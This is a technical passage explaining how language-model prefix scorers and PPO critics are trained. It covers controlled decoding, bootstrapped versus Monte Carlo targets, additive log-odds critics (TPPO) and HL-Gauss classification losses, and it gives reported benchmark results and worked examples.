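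Xie and colleagues therefore filter the inherited labels. They score both prefixes with a reward model trained on complete responses and drop the pair if the scores contradict the label. Each remaining pair gets a weight that grows with the margin between its scores, so a pair with a margin of 5 counts about 17 times as much as a near-tie. Across dialogue, summarisation and reasoning tasks, the filtered scorer raised GPT-4's ratings of existing search methods by 3.6% to 10.3%. But filtering also removes every case in which an unpromising opening led to the better response, and a scorer meant to predict outcomes needs to learn from such cases.

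### Steering results

Rashid and colleagues compared the methods on summaries of Reddit posts and on dialogues from Anthropic's dataset. A separate reward model scored 100 outputs for each method. The table gives the average reward and its standard error.

| Method | Reddit summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Base model without steering | −0.11 ± 0.28 | −1.42 ± 0.21 |
| Controlled decoding | 0.32 ± 0.33 | −1.08 ± 0.21 |
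| Unmodified reward model (ARGS) | 1.57 ± 0.21 | −0.97 ± 0.19 |
| Inherited labels | 2.36 ± 0.20 | −0.88 ± 0.19 |
| Best of 10 complete responses | 2.20 ± 0.19 | 0.17 ± 0.18 |

On summaries, training with inherited labels clearly beat the other two steering methods. On dialogue, the differences between the three were within error, and picking the best of ten complete responses did far better than any of them. The reward model for dialogue was about a twentieth the size of the base model, which may have limited all three.

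ARGS, which uses the unmodified reward model, also beat controlled decoding on summaries by about three standard errors, even though controlled decoding trains its scorer on prefixes and ARGS does not. If arbitrary prefix scores were the main problem in practice, controlled decoding should have done better. GPT-4's judgements give less support to this ranking. It preferred the inherited-label summaries to those from controlled decoding in 75% of cases and to those from ARGS in 73%, so it apparently rated the two weaker methods about the same.

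*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with other base models, reports a similar order but smaller differences. On summaries, ARGS scored 1.46 and controlled decoding 1.15, each with a standard error of 0.16. The inherited-label method scored 1.56, so it lost most of its earlier lead over ARGS, which uses the unmodified reward model. The experiments show that training on prefixes does not guarantee better steering, but how much it helps remains unclear.

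### Scoring a prefix by its best completion

The 2025 study proposes a method based on the best-completion score. It argues that steering is meant to improve the base model, so the score shouldn't depend on how the base model would finish. Suppose one opening leads to a reward of 6 or −6 with equal probability, and another always leads to 4. The mean scores are 0 and 4, so controlled decoding avoids the first opening even though the best response starts with it. Inherited labels can lead to the same mistake if most continuations of that opening in the dataset are bad.

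To learn the best-completion score without searching through all completions, the method uses a rule that links neighbouring positions:

$$V(x, y_{\le t}) = \max_z V(x, y_{\le t}, z)$$

The score of a prefix is the highest score among its one-token extensions. If this holds at every position, the score at the start equals the score of the best complete response. Training alternates between the usual Bradley–Terry loss on complete responses and a squared penalty for violating the rule. The network scores every next token at once, which makes the maximum quick to compute and speeds up generation. Producing the test summaries took 5 minutes, compared with about 30 for the other token-by-token methods.

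On summaries, the new method's average reward was 2.05, with a standard error of 0.15. This was clearly higher than the 1.56 for inherited labels and equal to the result of fine-tuning with PPO. On dialogue, the new method averaged 1.80 and inherited labels averaged 1.63, a difference within error.

Defining a prefix's score as the score of its best possible completion has two weaknesses. If any sequence of tokens is allowed, almost every prefix has an excellent completion, because the response could apologise and start again. An exact best-completion score would then hardly distinguish between prefixes, so the method's success probably depends on the network learning a less extreme score. Taking a maximum also favours overestimates. If ten next tokens are equally good and the errors in their scores are independent with a standard deviation of 1, the highest score will be about 1.5 too high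 on average.

The soft value avoids the first problem because it accounts for the probability of each completion. At $\beta = 1$, it also gives the opening that leads to 6 or −6 a higher score than the safe opening, 5.3 to 4. With a very large $\beta$, the safe opening scores higher, as it does under the mean.

### Why some prefixes are harder to value

Whichever definition a scorer uses, a single token can change how good a response is likely to be. In an example from Nikulkov, the prompt asked for the first ten Fibonacci numbers and the response had 10 in place of 8. A reward model was trained to predict its final score at every token. Its score stayed steady until the wrong number, dropped sharply there, and partly recovered as correct numbers followed. The model could have lowered its score one token earlier only by predicting the mistake.

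Rohatgi and colleagues built a task in which the outcome is settled one token early but is hard to recognise. A response is a string of binary digits, divided into segments of, say, four. The first three digits of each segment are random. The fourth is their parity, which is 0 if they contain an even number of 1s and 1 if they contain an odd number. A response earns 1 if every segment ends in 0, and 0 otherwise.

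| Segment so far | Chance that it will end, or has ended, in 0 | What the scorer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 0 | 50% | Nothing, as either ending is equally likely |
| 1 0 1 | 100% | Work out the parity of three digits |
| 1 0 1 0 | 100% | Read the last digit |

Parity is known to be hard for neural networks to learn by gradual adjustment. Changing any one digit reverses the answer, and knowing any two of the three digits doesn't help predict it, so a partly correct rule is no more accurate than guessing.

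The researchers trained a separate small network for each position on the exact rewards of sampled responses. They measured how often each network's scores would lead generation to choose a wrong digit in responses made of eight five-digit segments. The networks that scored finished segments learned much faster than those that scored segments one digit short, so for a while the scores could be used to detect a failed segment but not to prevent one.

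The two kinds of prefix differed only in the computation needed to get from the prefix to its value. The rewards contained no label noise, and the completions were equally random for both kinds, because the missing digit was already determined and all later digits were equally uncertain. Cleaner labels therefore would not have helped, but longer training or a network better suited to parity could have.

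Parity is an extreme case. Ordinary text usually gives a scorer partial clues, as the gradual rise in the correlations that Quamar and colleagues measured suggests. But a calculation or an argument can be hard to judge until its conclusion is written. Quamar and colleagues found fixed blocks of 32 tokens good enough for dialogue and film reviews, but used 64 for mathematics because shorter blocks often cut off a reasoning step.

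## Learning prefix values from final outcomes

A training set usually contains only one of the many ways the base model could finish a prefix. CD-FUDGE learns from that one ending (a Monte Carlo target), while CD-Q learns from its own estimate after one more token (a bootstrapped target). Even when every preference label is correct, Monte Carlo targets are noisy and bootstrapped targets contain the scorer's errors.

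### The noise in a single outcome

In the toy example from the first section, the Monte Carlo target for "Yes" is 4 with probability 0.25 and 0 otherwise. These targets average 1, the true value, but their variance is 0.25 × (4 − 1)² + 0.75 × (0 − 1)² = 3. For "Perhaps", which leads to 3 or 1 with equal probability, the variance is 1.

The reward can add noise of its own, for example if a different person rates the response each time. Let $G$ be the target and $y$ the completed response. The variance then splits into two parts:

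$$\mathrm{Var}(G) = \mathrm{Var}_y\big(\mathbb{E}[G \mid y]\big) + \mathbb{E}_y\big[\mathrm{Var}(G \mid y)\big]$$

The first part comes from differences between completions, and the second from random error in the reward for the same completion. If ratings in the toy example had random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, the second part would be 0.25. The total variance would then be 3.25 for "Yes" and 1.25 for "Perhaps". Differences between completions would account for 92% and 80% of it, so perfectly consistent ratings would remove only 8% and 20%.

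Even without errors in the reward, it takes many rollouts to tell two similar prefixes apart. Suppose responses either succeed or fail, and that one prefix leads to success 55% of the time and another 45%. With $n$ rollouts of each, the difference between the two observed success rates has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.55 \times 0.45 + 0.45 \times 0.55}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.495}{n}}$$

The true difference of 0.1 equals 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for 95% confidence, when $n$ is 1.96² × 0.495 / 0.1², or about 190.

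| Rollouts of each prefix | Chance of ranking the two correctly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 10 | about 67% |
| 50 | about 84% |
| 190 | about 97.5% |

Detecting a difference half as large would take about four times as many rollouts. If random errors reversed 20% of the recorded outcomes, the difference would shrink from 10 points to 6, and the number of rollouts needed would rise to about 530.

Almost every prefix longer than a few words occurs only once in a prefix scorer's training data, with one ending rather than 190 rollouts. The scorer therefore has to combine the outcomes of prefixes that it treats as similar, which works only if those prefixes have similar values.

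### One outcome per response

A Monte Carlo loss has one term for every token, which makes the training set look larger than it is. Ten thousand responses of 200 tokens provide two million terms but only 10,000 outcomes, because all the prefixes of a response share its final reward. If 100 of these responses begin in a similar way and about half succeed, the standard error of their success rate is about 5 percentage points. Treating their 20,000 tokens as independent labels would wrongly give a standard error of about 0.35 points.

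Sharing an outcome can also flatten a scorer's predictions. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, show this by splitting the squared error for one response with outcome $R$ and predictions $v_1, \dots, v_T$ into two parts:

$$\text{mean squared error} = (R - \bar v)^2 + s^2$$

Here $\bar v$ is the average prediction and $s^2$ is the variance of the predictions within the response. The second part penalises any variation in the predictions, even if the true value varies. Suppose a response succeeds and its true value is 0.5 during the first half and 0.9 during the second. Predicting these values exactly gives a loss of 0.13, but predicting 0.7 throughout gives only 0.09.

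With unlimited data, the true values still have the lowest average loss, because the first half of a response doesn't reveal which ending will follow. But when data is limited, a network can learn to recognise individual training responses and predict their outcomes from the start, which also produces flat predictions.

Li and colleagues reduced the problem by applying the loss at only three positions in each response, at 30%, 60% and 90% of its length, with a fourth near the end of very long responses. In tests on PPO critics, squared prediction error fell by 36%, 11% and 21% at the three positions. A 4-billion-parameter language model's average accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 37.6% to 45.6%. Using 16 or 64 positions was little or no better than using every token.

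Discarding nearly all the terms in the loss did no harm, as expected if tokens from the same response add few independent labels. The flattening penalty explains the improvement less fully, because using three randomly chosen positions should also have weakened the penalty, but accuracy was only 36.6%. Li and colleagues attribute this low accuracy to spacing, since neighbouring positions produce almost the same update to the network.

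Predictions can become so flat that they reflect little more than the prompt's difficulty. In *Hista and Numca*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) froze a language model and trained a critic on responses it had already generated, as is done for a prefix scorer. They then compared the critic's predictions for about 5,000 unfinished solutions to mathematics problems with the average outcome of 20 rollouts from each. The critic's mean absolute error was 0.161 on data it had not seen. Using the average reward of 40 responses to the same prompt as the prediction for every prefix, without reading the prefix, gave an error of 0.164.

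An average of 20 outcomes is off by about 0.11 when the success rate is near 50%, so noise in the reference values hides some, but not all, of the differences between methods. Chen and colleagues also grouped responses that had reached the same intermediate numbers in a calculation and averaged their rewards, which reduced the error to 0.136. On science questions, where such numbers are rare, this method did no better than the prompt's average.

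Noise also differs between prompts. Outcomes vary most when a prompt has a 50% success rate and hardly vary when nearly every response succeeds. Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026) found in *EasyPPO* that noisy prompts can dominate a critic's updates. They divide each prompt's loss by the standard deviation of its sampled rewards, so that the noise from different prompts has a similar influence.

*Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) trained two kinds of critic on the same fixed value function. Generative critics, which write their estimates as text, improved more with model size than critics that output a number. Some of a critic's inaccuracy may therefore come from its design rather than from noisy targets.

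### Random and systematic errors in the reward

Squared error can recover the right value from noisy targets because of a simple identity. For one prefix and a prediction $v$, the average loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(v-G)^2\big] = \big(v - \mathbb{E}[G]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(G)$$

The prediction has no effect on the variance, so the best prediction is always the average target. Mudgal and colleagues prove the corresponding result for training. If the responses come from the base model, the average update from CD-FUDGE's loss equals the update from a loss that uses the true values.

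The average target is only as good as the rewards, however. Write the recorded reward as $r + b + \eta$, where $r$ is the correct reward, $b$ is an error that is always the same for a given response, and $\eta$ is a random error that averages zero and changes with each rating. The best prediction is then

$$\mathbb{E}[G] = V + \mathbb{E}[b]$$

where both averages are over completions of the prefix. The random error disappears, and the systematic error remains.

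A trained reward model always gives a response the same score, so $\eta$ is zero and the effects of human label noise are part of $b$. Suppose mistaken labels have led the reward model to add half a point for bullet points. If every completion of a prefix contains them, the prefix's value is half a point too high, however many rollouts one samples. If half the completions contain them, the value is a quarter of a point too high. Errors that vary between completions can cancel out in a prefix's average, but a complete response has no further completions to average over, so it keeps its full error.

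More rollouts therefore reduce the effect of randomness in the completions but can't correct a reward model's mistakes. They would also reduce the effect of random rating errors if people, or a language model whose judgements vary, gave every training response a new rating. The controlled decoding experiment used a fixed reward model, so the noise in CD-FUDGE's targets came from the completions.

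Label noise also pulls a reward model's scores closer together. If it shrinks all score differences by the same factor, the ranking of prefixes doesn't change, because the differences between their average rewards shrink by that factor too. The ranking also doesn't become harder to learn, since the noise from different completions shrinks in proportion. Token-by-token reweighting would need a larger $\lambda$ to have the same effect, while blockwise selection would need no adjustment.

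But random label errors shrink large differences more than small ones, which can change the ranking. Suppose every completion of prefix A is 2 points better than a reference response, while completions of prefix B are equally likely to be 5 points better or equal to it. The true averages are 2 for A and 2.5 for B. If the reward model learns each difference from direct comparisons with the reference, and a fifth of the labels are wrong, it learns 0.99 instead of 2 and 1.36 instead of 5. The averages become 0.99 for A and 0.68 for B, so A wrongly ranks higher.

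### Errors in bootstrapped targets

CD-Q's target doesn't depend on which completion occurred, so it avoids the main source of noise in Monte Carlo targets. But it is only as accurate as the scorer's own estimates. If CD-Q scores "Yes gladly" at 6 instead of 4, the target for "Yes" becomes 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 instead of 1. If the scorer learns this value, the target for the bare prompt becomes 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.7 instead of 1.4.

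Errors can also build up from the end of the response back to earlier prefixes. Errors in different directions partly cancel, but if each step adds an error of 0.01 in the same direction, a prefix 100 tokens from the end will be off by 1 point.

Many critics mix the two targets using a parameter $\lambda$, which is unrelated to the $\lambda$ that sets the strength of steering. At $\lambda = 1$ the target is the final reward, and at $\lambda = 0$ it is the critic's estimate one token later. For a prefix $k$ tokens from the end, the final reward has a weight of $\lambda^k$. At 100 tokens from the end, this weight is 37% for $\lambda = 0.99$ but only 0.6% for $\lambda = 0.95$, so in the second case the target consists almost entirely of the critic's own estimates.

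Such targets can make a critic look better than it is. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) measured explained variance, the share of the variation in the targets that a critic's predictions account for. With $\lambda = 0.99$, explained variance quickly approached 100% because the critic was largely predicting its own earlier output, but training of the language model remained unstable. When the critic was trained on final rewards instead, with $\lambda = 0.99$ kept for updating the language model, explained variance was lower but the language model trained faster and more steadily. The idea of using separate settings for the critic and the language model comes from *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025), which examines biased value estimates in long chains of reasoning.

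Whether final outcomes or bootstrapped estimates are the better target depends on the amount of data. The mean squared error of an estimate is its squared bias plus its variance, and only the variance shrinks with more samples. Suppose a prefix succeeds about half the time and a bootstrapped estimate of its value has a bias of 0.05 and no variance. Averaging $n$ final outcomes gives a mean squared error of about 0.25/$n$, which is lower than the bootstrapped estimate's 0.05² when $n$ is more than about 100.

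*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) found the same trade-off when training language models. Across more than 1,200 training runs, PPO generally did better than GRPO, which uses no critic, when each update used few responses. On mathematics problems, GRPO overtook a heavily bootstrapped version of PPO once updates used about 1,000 responses, but only matched versions that relied less on bootstrapping.

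This trade-off could explain why CD-Q predicted length better than CD-FUDGE but did no better on preferences. If a response is equally likely to end after 5 or 200 tokens, the length reward is −5.3 or −1.6, so CD-FUDGE's targets have a standard deviation of 1.8. CD-Q avoids that noise. On preferences, both scorers ranked complete responses poorly, so CD-Q probably passed inaccurate values back to earlier prefixes. This bias may have reduced its accuracy about as much as noise reduced CD-FUDGE's. Testing this would require comparing both scorers' predictions with the results of many rollouts from unfinished responses, which Mudgal and colleagues did not do.

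### Checking critics against rollouts

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) made an early comparison of this kind for critics. It estimated reference values by sampling 256 rollouts from each step of a language model's solutions to competition mathematics problems, which gave each value a standard error of at most about 0.03. At best, 65% of the critic's predictions were within 0.05 of the reference. Given five possible next steps, the critic chose the best one about as often as random guessing would for most of training. Its explained variance was still between 0.7 and 0.9, which a critic can achieve by recognising which problems are easy, even if it can't distinguish good steps from bad ones.

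The critic's predictions were worse for later steps. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that it had memorised typical openings but could not generalise to later text, which is more varied.

Their alternative, VinePPO, replaces the critic with the average outcome of nine new rollouts from each step. Between 70% and 90% of these averages were within 0.05 of the reference. Nine rollouts are far too few to get this close reliably when a prefix's outcome is uncertain. If the true value is 0.5, the closest possible averages are 4/9 and 5/9, which are both more than 0.05 away. The high accuracy must therefore come mostly from prefixes that almost always succeed or almost always fail.

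Despite the noise, VinePPO reached ordinary PPO's best accuracy in 2.8 times fewer updates with a 7-billion-parameter model and 9 times fewer with a 1.1-billion-parameter model. Sampling the rollouts made each update slower, but VinePPO was still faster overall, by a factor of about 1.5 with the larger model and about 3 with the smaller one. Accuracy rose as the number of rollouts increased from one to three to nine.

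*TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether critics can at least tell if a response is getting better or worse. The study took responses to 64 mathematics problems at five stages of training and estimated the chance of success at nine points in each response, using 128 rollouts per point, or about 5.9 million in total. It then checked whether the critic's predictions rose and fell with these estimates from one point to the next.

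An ordinary PPO critic got the direction right 50.3% of the time at the first stage and 45.9% at the last. In one response, the model correctly wrote that $\sin^2 x = 0$ in a particular case, then wrongly gave $x = 0$ as the only solution. The estimated chance of success fell by 99 points, while the critic's prediction rose by 4.

### Adding up the evidence from each token

Wang and colleagues' remedy, Tracking-Value PPO (TPPO), changes what the critic has to predict. It applies to tasks where a response either succeeds or fails, so that the value $V_t$ of a prefix is its probability of success. Suppose the model now produces the token $z$. The probability that it produces $z$ and then succeeds is $V_t\,P(z \mid \text{success})$, and the probability that it produces $z$ and then fails is $(1-V_t)\,P(z \mid \text{failure})$. Dividing one by the other gives the odds of success after the new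 token:

$$\frac{V_{t+1}}{1-V_{t+1}} = \frac{V_t}{1-V_t} \times \frac{P(z \mid \text{success})}{P(z \mid \text{failure})}$$

This is Bayes' rule, with the token as evidence about the outcome. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

$$\log\frac{V_{t+1}}{1-V_{t+1}} = \log\frac{V_t}{1-V_t} + \log\frac{P(z \mid \text{success})}{P(z \mid \text{failure})}$$

For example, suppose a prefix has a 50% chance of success, and the next token is three times as common in responses that fail as in those that succeed. The odds fall from 1 to 1/3, or a 25% chance of success. A second token of the same kind reduces the odds to 1/9 and the chance to 10%. Each token subtracts log 3, or about 1.1, from the log-odds.

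An ordinary critic predicts the value at each position separately. TPPO's critic outputs a number $f_i$ at each position, adds up the numbers so far, and converts the sum into a probability with the logistic function:

$$\hat V_t = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t} f_i\Big)$$

The first number sets the starting log-odds, and each later number changes them. When a token makes no difference, the correct output is just zero, whereas an ordinary critic has to reproduce the same value from a slightly different text.

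Training still uses only the final outcome $R$, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The loss is cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting probabilities. Each output affects every later prediction, so the gradient of the loss with respect to $f_i$ combines all the later errors:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial f_i} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=i}^{T}\big(\hat V_t - R\big)$$

Different positions therefore receive different training signals, although they share one outcome. The learned outputs may not match the true log-ratios, because many sets of outputs can fit a limited number of outcomes. The method also doesn't apply directly to most prefix scorers, because a preference reward model's scores aren't simply success or failure. It would suit a task like the one in FUDGE, where the finished text either has the chosen attribute or doesn't.

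Wang and colleagues compared the critics while keeping the language model fixed. They calculated accuracy for all intervals where the estimated chance of success changed, and again for only those where the change exceeded its standard error.

| Critic | Correct direction, all changes | Correct direction, clearer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, squared error | 50.5% | 51.2% |
| Ordinary, cross-entropy | 50.7% | 51.1% |
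| TPPO, cross-entropy | 52.7% | 53.9% |

The results for both ordinary critics are consistent with guessing. TPPO outperforms the ordinary critic with the same loss by 2.0 points on all changes and 2.8 points on clearer ones, and each difference is a little more than twice its standard error.

The improvement in the language models was much larger. With eight responses per problem during training, a 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks was 7.0 points higher than with ordinary PPO, and an 8-billion-parameter model's was 8.4 points higher. A 3-billion-parameter model from a different family gained 3.6 points.

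### Why a small gain in accuracy went with a large gain in performance

Part of the answer is that the fixed-model comparison understates how much the critics differed in the full training runs. From the second checkpoint on, TPPO's critic was 3.9 to 6.8 points more accurate than PPO's about the direction of changes, partly because PPO's critic got worse. However, each critic scored responses from its own language model, so some of this difference may come from the responses rather than the critics.

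Directional accuracy is also a crude measure. It counts a change of 2 points as much as a drop of 99, although the larger drop matters far more for training. The reference values contain errors. With 128 rollouts at each point, the difference between two success rates near 50% has a standard error of about 6 points, so the estimates sometimes give the wrong direction for a small change. If the estimated direction were wrong a fifth of the time, a critic with a true accuracy of 54.5% would score 52.7%. Correcting for this would make TPPO's lead somewhat larger, but still small.

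The critic's role in PPO offers a better explanation. In the main experiments, training adjusted the probability of each token according to its advantage, $R - \hat V_t$, the final outcome minus the predicted value. Li and colleagues explain that an error in $\hat V_t$ doesn't change the average update if the error depends only on the prefix and not on the next token. The outcome still shows which responses succeeded. The error does change the noise in each update, and PPO limits the size of its updates in a way that can turn this noise into lasting differences. A critic can therefore help by making training steadier, even if it is rarely right about individual steps. Wang and colleagues did observe smaller gradients with TPPO.

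Bounding the predictions may account for some of the benefit. An ordinary critic can predict a value of 1.1 even though the highest possible reward is 1. A successful response then gets an advantage of −0.1, and training makes it less likely. TPPO's predictions always lie between 0 and 1, so successful responses get positive advantages and failed ones get negative advantages. Wang and colleagues report that the sign of TPPO's advantages agreed with the rollout estimates 15 to 20 points more often than PPO's at the last four checkpoints. Any critic with bounded outputs would have much of this benefit, with or without the additive form. Qi and colleagues found that bounding a critic's predictions was enough to stabilise training in a small test and also helped on a larger dataset.

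Wang and colleagues tested this by giving an ordinary critic bounded outputs and cross-entropy loss. The language model trained with this critic did better than with ordinary PPO but worse than with TPPO, so the additive form seems to help. The additive form wasn't enough by itself, since TPPO with squared error deteriorated early in training.

The size of the gains also depends on the baseline. Li and colleagues used the same two starting models and the same seven benchmarks, but different training problems:

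| Study | Model size | Ordinary PPO | With the new critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 4 billion | 37.6% | 45.6% |
| Li and colleagues | 8 billion | 48.5% | 50.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | 4 billion | 34.6% | 41.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | 8 billion | 37.5% | 45.9% |

For the larger model, ordinary PPO in one study did better than TPPO in the other, so the 8.4-point gain may partly reflect a training setup in which ordinary PPO did poorly.

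A prefix scorer's base model is frozen, so the scorer can't benefit from steadier training of the language model. The more relevant comparison is therefore the one with a fixed language model, where the additive form improved directional accuracy by only 2 to 3 points.

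## Training value functions by classification

CD-FUDGE, CD-Q and ordinary PPO critics output one number for each prefix and are trained with squared error. Classification instead trains a network to output a probability distribution over a range of possible values, and the mean of that distribution is the prediction. In recent experiments, classification made critics better calibrated, and the language models trained with them solved more problems. Those experiments used mathematics, search questions, games and a toxicity test, and none of the studies in this section tested classification on human preferences.

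### From a number to a histogram

The best-known version is HL-Gauss, which combines a histogram loss with a Gaussian distribution. It divides the range of possible values into $m$ bins of width $\Delta$ with centres $z_1, \dots, z_m$. The network outputs one number per bin, and a softmax turns these into probabilities $p_i$.

The training target has to become a histogram too. HL-Gauss centres a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ on the target $G$ and gives each bin the share of the distribution that falls inside it:

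$$q_i = \Phi\left(\frac{z_i + \Delta/2 - G}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\left(\frac{z_i - \Delta/2 - G}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If part of the curve lies outside the range, HL-Gauss rescales the shares so that they sum to one. Training minimises the cross-entropy between the two histograms, and the mean of the predicted histogram gives the value:

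$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} q_i \log p_i, \qquad \hat V = \sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i z_i$$

In the toy example from the first section, the prefix "Yes" leads to a reward of 4 a quarter of the time and otherwise to 0. With bins of width 1 and $\sigma = 0.75$, the histograms are:

| Bin centre | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target when the reward is 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
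| Target when the reward is 0 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best prediction for "Yes" | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

Cross-entropy is lowest when the prediction equals the average of the targets, weighted by how often they occur. This average histogram has a mean of 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 0 = 1, the true value of the prefix. Squared error would also lead to 1, but only the histogram shows that the outcome is usually poor and occasionally excellent.

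One-hot and two-hot targets are simpler. A one-hot target puts all the probability on the bin that contains $G$, so it loses $G$'s position within the bin. A two-hot target divides the probability between the two nearest centres so that the mean equals $G$. For example, a reward of 3.7 becomes 0.3 on bin 3 and 0.7 on bin 4. HL-Gauss spreads the probability further, which gives partial credit to predictions in neighbouring bins.

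### Noisy rewards and moving targets

*Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024) replaced squared error with HL-Gauss in several areas of reinforcement learning. Performance rose by about 30% on a set of Atari games with one type of large network, by 40% on the word game Wordle and by 67% on a simulated robot that picks up kitchen objects. On Atari, a softmax output trained with squared error brought no improvement, so the gains there came mostly from the cross-entropy loss.

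The researchers then tested whether classification is more robust to noise. They trained networks on recorded Atari games after adding a random number between 0 and $\eta$ to every reward, with $\eta$ set to 0.1, 0.3 or 1. Performance fell as the noise grew, but more slowly with HL-Gauss. One likely reason is that cross-entropy limits the effect of a single extreme target. The gradient of the loss with respect to the network's output for bin $i$ is $p_i - q_i$, which lies between −1 and 1, whereas the gradient of squared error grows with the size of the error.

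This noise was independent from one reward to the next, unlike the errors of a frozen reward model. The Atari result is therefore weak evidence about errors that a prefix scorer learns from its reward model.

Randomness in what happens next in a game is a closer parallel to randomness in how a response continues. Atari researchers often make the console repeat the previous action with 25% probability, whatever the player chooses. According to the paper's text, HL-Gauss beat squared error under this rule and did about equally well without it. The caption of the corresponding plot gives the opposite result, so this evidence is hard to use.

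One experiment suggests that prefix scorers might gain less from HL-Gauss than other value functions do. Most of the Atari networks learned the value of playing the best move according to their own current estimates, so their targets kept changing. When Farebrother and colleagues instead trained the networks to learn the value of the fixed player that had produced the recordings, HL-Gauss lost most of its advantage. A prefix scorer for controlled decoding is in a similar position because its base model is fixed.

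The chess experiment, however, suggests that classification can help even when the teacher never changes, at least with 15 billion training examples. The networks were trained to predict the position values of Stockfish, a strong chess program, much as a prefix scorer is trained to predict a reward model's scores. HL-Gauss beat one-hot targets. The researchers left out squared error because earlier work had found it worse than one-hot targets on the same task.

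### Classification in a PPO critic

*Start Classifying* (2026) applied HL-Gauss to the critics of language models. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They changed only the critic's output layer and loss. The critic had 101 bins between −0.1 and 1.1, and $\sigma$ was 0.009, or three-quarters of a bin. The range extends beyond 0 and 1 because ending it there would cut off half of the normal curve centered on each reward.

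Critics with other targets served as controls. One had a single yes-or-no output for the probability of success, which is equivalent to two bins. Others used one-hot and two-hot targets. The comparison also included DAPO, which is related to GRPO and needs no critic. The table gives averages over five sets of competition problems, with 256 attempts at each problem.

| Training method | Correct attempts | Problems solved at least once |
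|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 4.6% | 40.7% |
| DAPO, no critic | 16.0% | 42.3% |
| PPO, squared error | 15.9% | 38.5% |
| PPO, two bins | 15.5% | 45.7% |
| PPO, one-hot | 14.9% | 43.5% |
| PPO, two-hot | 17.5% | 45.0% |
| PPO, HL-Gauss | 18.7% | 48.1% |

With ordinary PPO, the model answered correctly far more often than before training but solved fewer distinct problems. With HL-Gauss, both figures rose. HL-Gauss also helped two other models: a 4-billion-parameter model from a newer family went from 15.3% to 17.2% correct attempts, and a model that answers questions using a search engine went from 44.9% to 47.1%.

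The two-bin critic increased the number of problems solved at least once but not the share of correct attempts, so classification alone accounts for only part of the improvement. A larger output layer isn't enough either, since the one-hot critic had a larger layer but produced fewer correct attempts than the critic trained with squared error. The researchers conclude that the smoothed target matters.

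The controls leave some doubt about this. Every target in the mathematics experiment was exactly 0 or 1. With bins like these, a two-hot target puts about 92% of its probability on the bin that a one-hot target uses, whether the response failed or succeeded. The two critics had almost the same task, yet the resulting language models differed by 2.7 points, nearly as much as the 2.9-point gain from HL-Gauss. Either a little smoothing has a large effect or random variation in training does. It is hard to tell which, because the table gives one figure per method without error bars.

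The smoothing width also mattered. Widening $\sigma$ from three-quarters of a bin to a full bin reduced the share of correct attempts from 18.7% to 17.0%, below the two-hot result. On Atari, by contrast, Farebrother and colleagues found that a wide range of widths beat two-hot targets. HL-Gauss's lead is unlikely to be entirely due to chance, because it also made gains on other models and tasks, but the exact size of the lead is uncertain.

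### Better calibrated predictions

The study also checked the critics' predictions on 7,680 prefixes from solutions to one competition's problems, estimating each prefix's chance of success from 256 rollouts. The Brier score, which measures the squared error of predicted probabilities, was 19.4% lower for HL-Gauss than for the ordinary critic. The calibration error, the typical difference between predicted and actual success rates, was 18.4% lower. The improvement was greatest on prefixes that would probably fail, where the Brier score was 0.121 for HL-Gauss and 0.296 for the ordinary critic.

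The average advantages show the same problem from another side. An advantage is the final outcome minus the critic's prediction, so the average predictions follow from them:

| Critic at the end of training | Average prediction, successful responses | Average prediction, failed responses |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| HL-Gauss | 0.54 | 0.47 |

The ordinary critic gave failed responses a 60% chance of success on average, so PPO penalized them by an average of 0.60. The average reward for successes was only 0.23. With HL-Gauss, the average penalty and reward were almost equal. *Start Classifying* treats this balance as desirable, but the comparison with rollouts is stronger evidence of a good critic. Equal sizes don't by themselves show that a critic is good. If a critic is right on average and a share $s$ of responses succeed, the average penalty divided by the average reward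 is $s/(1-s)$, which equals 1 only when half the responses succeed.

For steering, the order of the scores often matters more than their calibration, and the evidence for HL-Gauss is weaker on order. In the table, the ordinary critic's predictions for successful and failed responses were 0.18 apart, while HL-Gauss's were only 0.08 apart. The ordinary critic had the wider gap at three of the four checkpoints. An overconfident critic can have a wide gap without ranking responses any better, so this doesn't show that squared error is better for ranking. But it gives no reason to think that HL-Gauss would have raised a pairwise accuracy of 63% by much.

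### Why the loss matters when the average is the same

As the previous section explained, squared error leads to the right average. Cross-entropy leads to the same average, so with unlimited data and perfect training, the two losses would produce the same critic. The advantage of classification must therefore come from how a real network learns from limited data.

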